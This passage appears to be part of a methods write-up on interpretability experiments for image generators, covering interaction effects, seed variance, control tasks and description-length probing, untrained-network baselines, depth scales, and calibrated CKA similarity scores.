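The total variation is 0.0675. Pairing and architecture each contribute $4 \times 0.075^2 = 0.0225$, or a third. The remaining third is an *interaction*, the part that separate effects of pairing and architecture can't explain. The peak moves only when a transformer learns pairing B, so neither cause is the main one. A study would find no effect of pairing if it tested only convolutional networks, and a large effect if it tested only transformers.

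Real peaks would also vary from seed to seed. If their standard deviation were 0.05, a single run for each combination would give the average difference between architectures a standard error of 0.05, which is as large as the difference in the original example. Five seeds would reduce the standard error to 0.022. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its standard error is twice as large, and the same precision takes four times as many runs.

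### Control tasks for probes

High accuracy can reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the layer represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a test for this using probes that predicted each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at the control task only by memorising a tag for each word. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

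A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). A depth profile could therefore peak at different layers depending on whether it measures accuracy or selectivity.

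Pictures have no vocabulary, so an image generator needs a different control. One could be adapted from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which probes a language model's states at successive positions in a chain of reasoning and trains separate control probes for each task and layer. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at that position.

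The same controls would work for positions in a picture. Loos and Linhardt found position easy to read in some U-Net layers, so if trees usually stand in the middle, a probe could predict "tree" partly from position. For a property of the whole picture, one could sort the pictures into narrow groups by main colour and layout, then give each group a random label.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its control tag never changes. The best model for the control task therefore only memorises each word's tag, and the task hardly resembles natural language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can encode the labels using the activations, and reports that this requires less tuning of the probe. A shift in the profile would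 be more convincing if it appeared in all three of accuracy, selectivity and description length.

### Untrained networks and unequal depths

To measure how much of a profile exists before training, one would run the latents through a network with random weights and probe its layers for properties of the paired pictures. If brightness can be read from the latent, random layers will pass some of that information on. How well a property can be read from the latent depends on the pairing, so each combination of architecture and pairing needs its own baseline. In the study by Mahner and colleagues, untrained networks scored near the bottom of the scale, which suggests that training produced the similarities they found.

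Comparing a 12-layer network with a 28-layer one requires a common scale. Relative depth is the obvious choice, but it depends on what counts as a layer. For example, a transformer block contains an attention step and a small feedforward network, and these could count as one layer or two.

Varying the depth within each architecture would show whether relative depth is a sensible scale. Sundaresha (2025), in *Designing Parameter and Compute Efficient Diffusion Transformers using Distillation*, trained diffusion transformers of many shapes on stored CIFAR-10 pairs. With 0.42 million parameters each, narrow students with 9 and 21 blocks reached FIDs of 28.52 and 32.81, and a wider one with 5 blocks reached 29.14. Depth can therefore vary fourfold without a large change in quality, although a student with a single block had a much worse FID of 57.07. If "dog" peaked halfway through all three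 networks, relative depth would be suitable. If it always peaked at the third block, counting blocks from the latent would make more sense.

Comparing the order in which concepts peak doesn't depend on how depth is counted. If layout peaks before colour in one architecture and after it in another, stretching the depth scale can't make the profiles match.

### Similarity scores

Instead of probing for particular concepts, one can measure how similar two layers are overall. A common score is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of $X$ and $Y$ contain the activations for one picture, with the average subtracted. Then

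$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

The score is 1 if the layers differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. It should be close to 0 if they are unrelated, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that unrelated layers score higher when they are wider. Two unrelated layers of $d$ independent Gaussian activations score about $d/(n + d)$ on $n$ pictures. With 1,000 pictures, this gives 0.20 for a width of 256 and 0.51 for a width of 1,024. The experimenter can reduce this effect by generating more pictures. With 50,000, the score for the wider layers falls to 0.02.

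Depth inflates the scores in another way. Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare all pairs and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 24-layer networks have 576. With more pairs, chance alone produces a higher best score.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the order of the pictures in one network, using the same order for all its layers, and then finding the highest score again. Repeating this, for example 200 times, shows how high chance scores usually get. If $\tau$ is the level that only 5% of them exceed, the calibrated version of a score $s$ is

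$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration method to 204 pairs of vision and language models to re-examine the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Linear CKA rose with the ability of the language model, but calibration reduced the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45. A second score, which measures how many of an example's ten nearest neighbours two models share, still had a correlation of about 0.85 after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which examples are close to each other, but find little evidence that they converge on the overall geometry. The crossed experiment should therefore use both kinds of score, because the activations of two generators could have the same nearest neighbours but a different overall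 geometry.

Calibration tests only whether two layers are related at all. Generators that turn the same noise into the same picture will nearly always pass, since their layers all depend on the same latents. A better reference is the similarity between two networks with the same architecture and table but different seeds. If a convolutional network is as similar to a transformer, layer by layer, as it is to another convolutional network, the score shows no effect of architecture.
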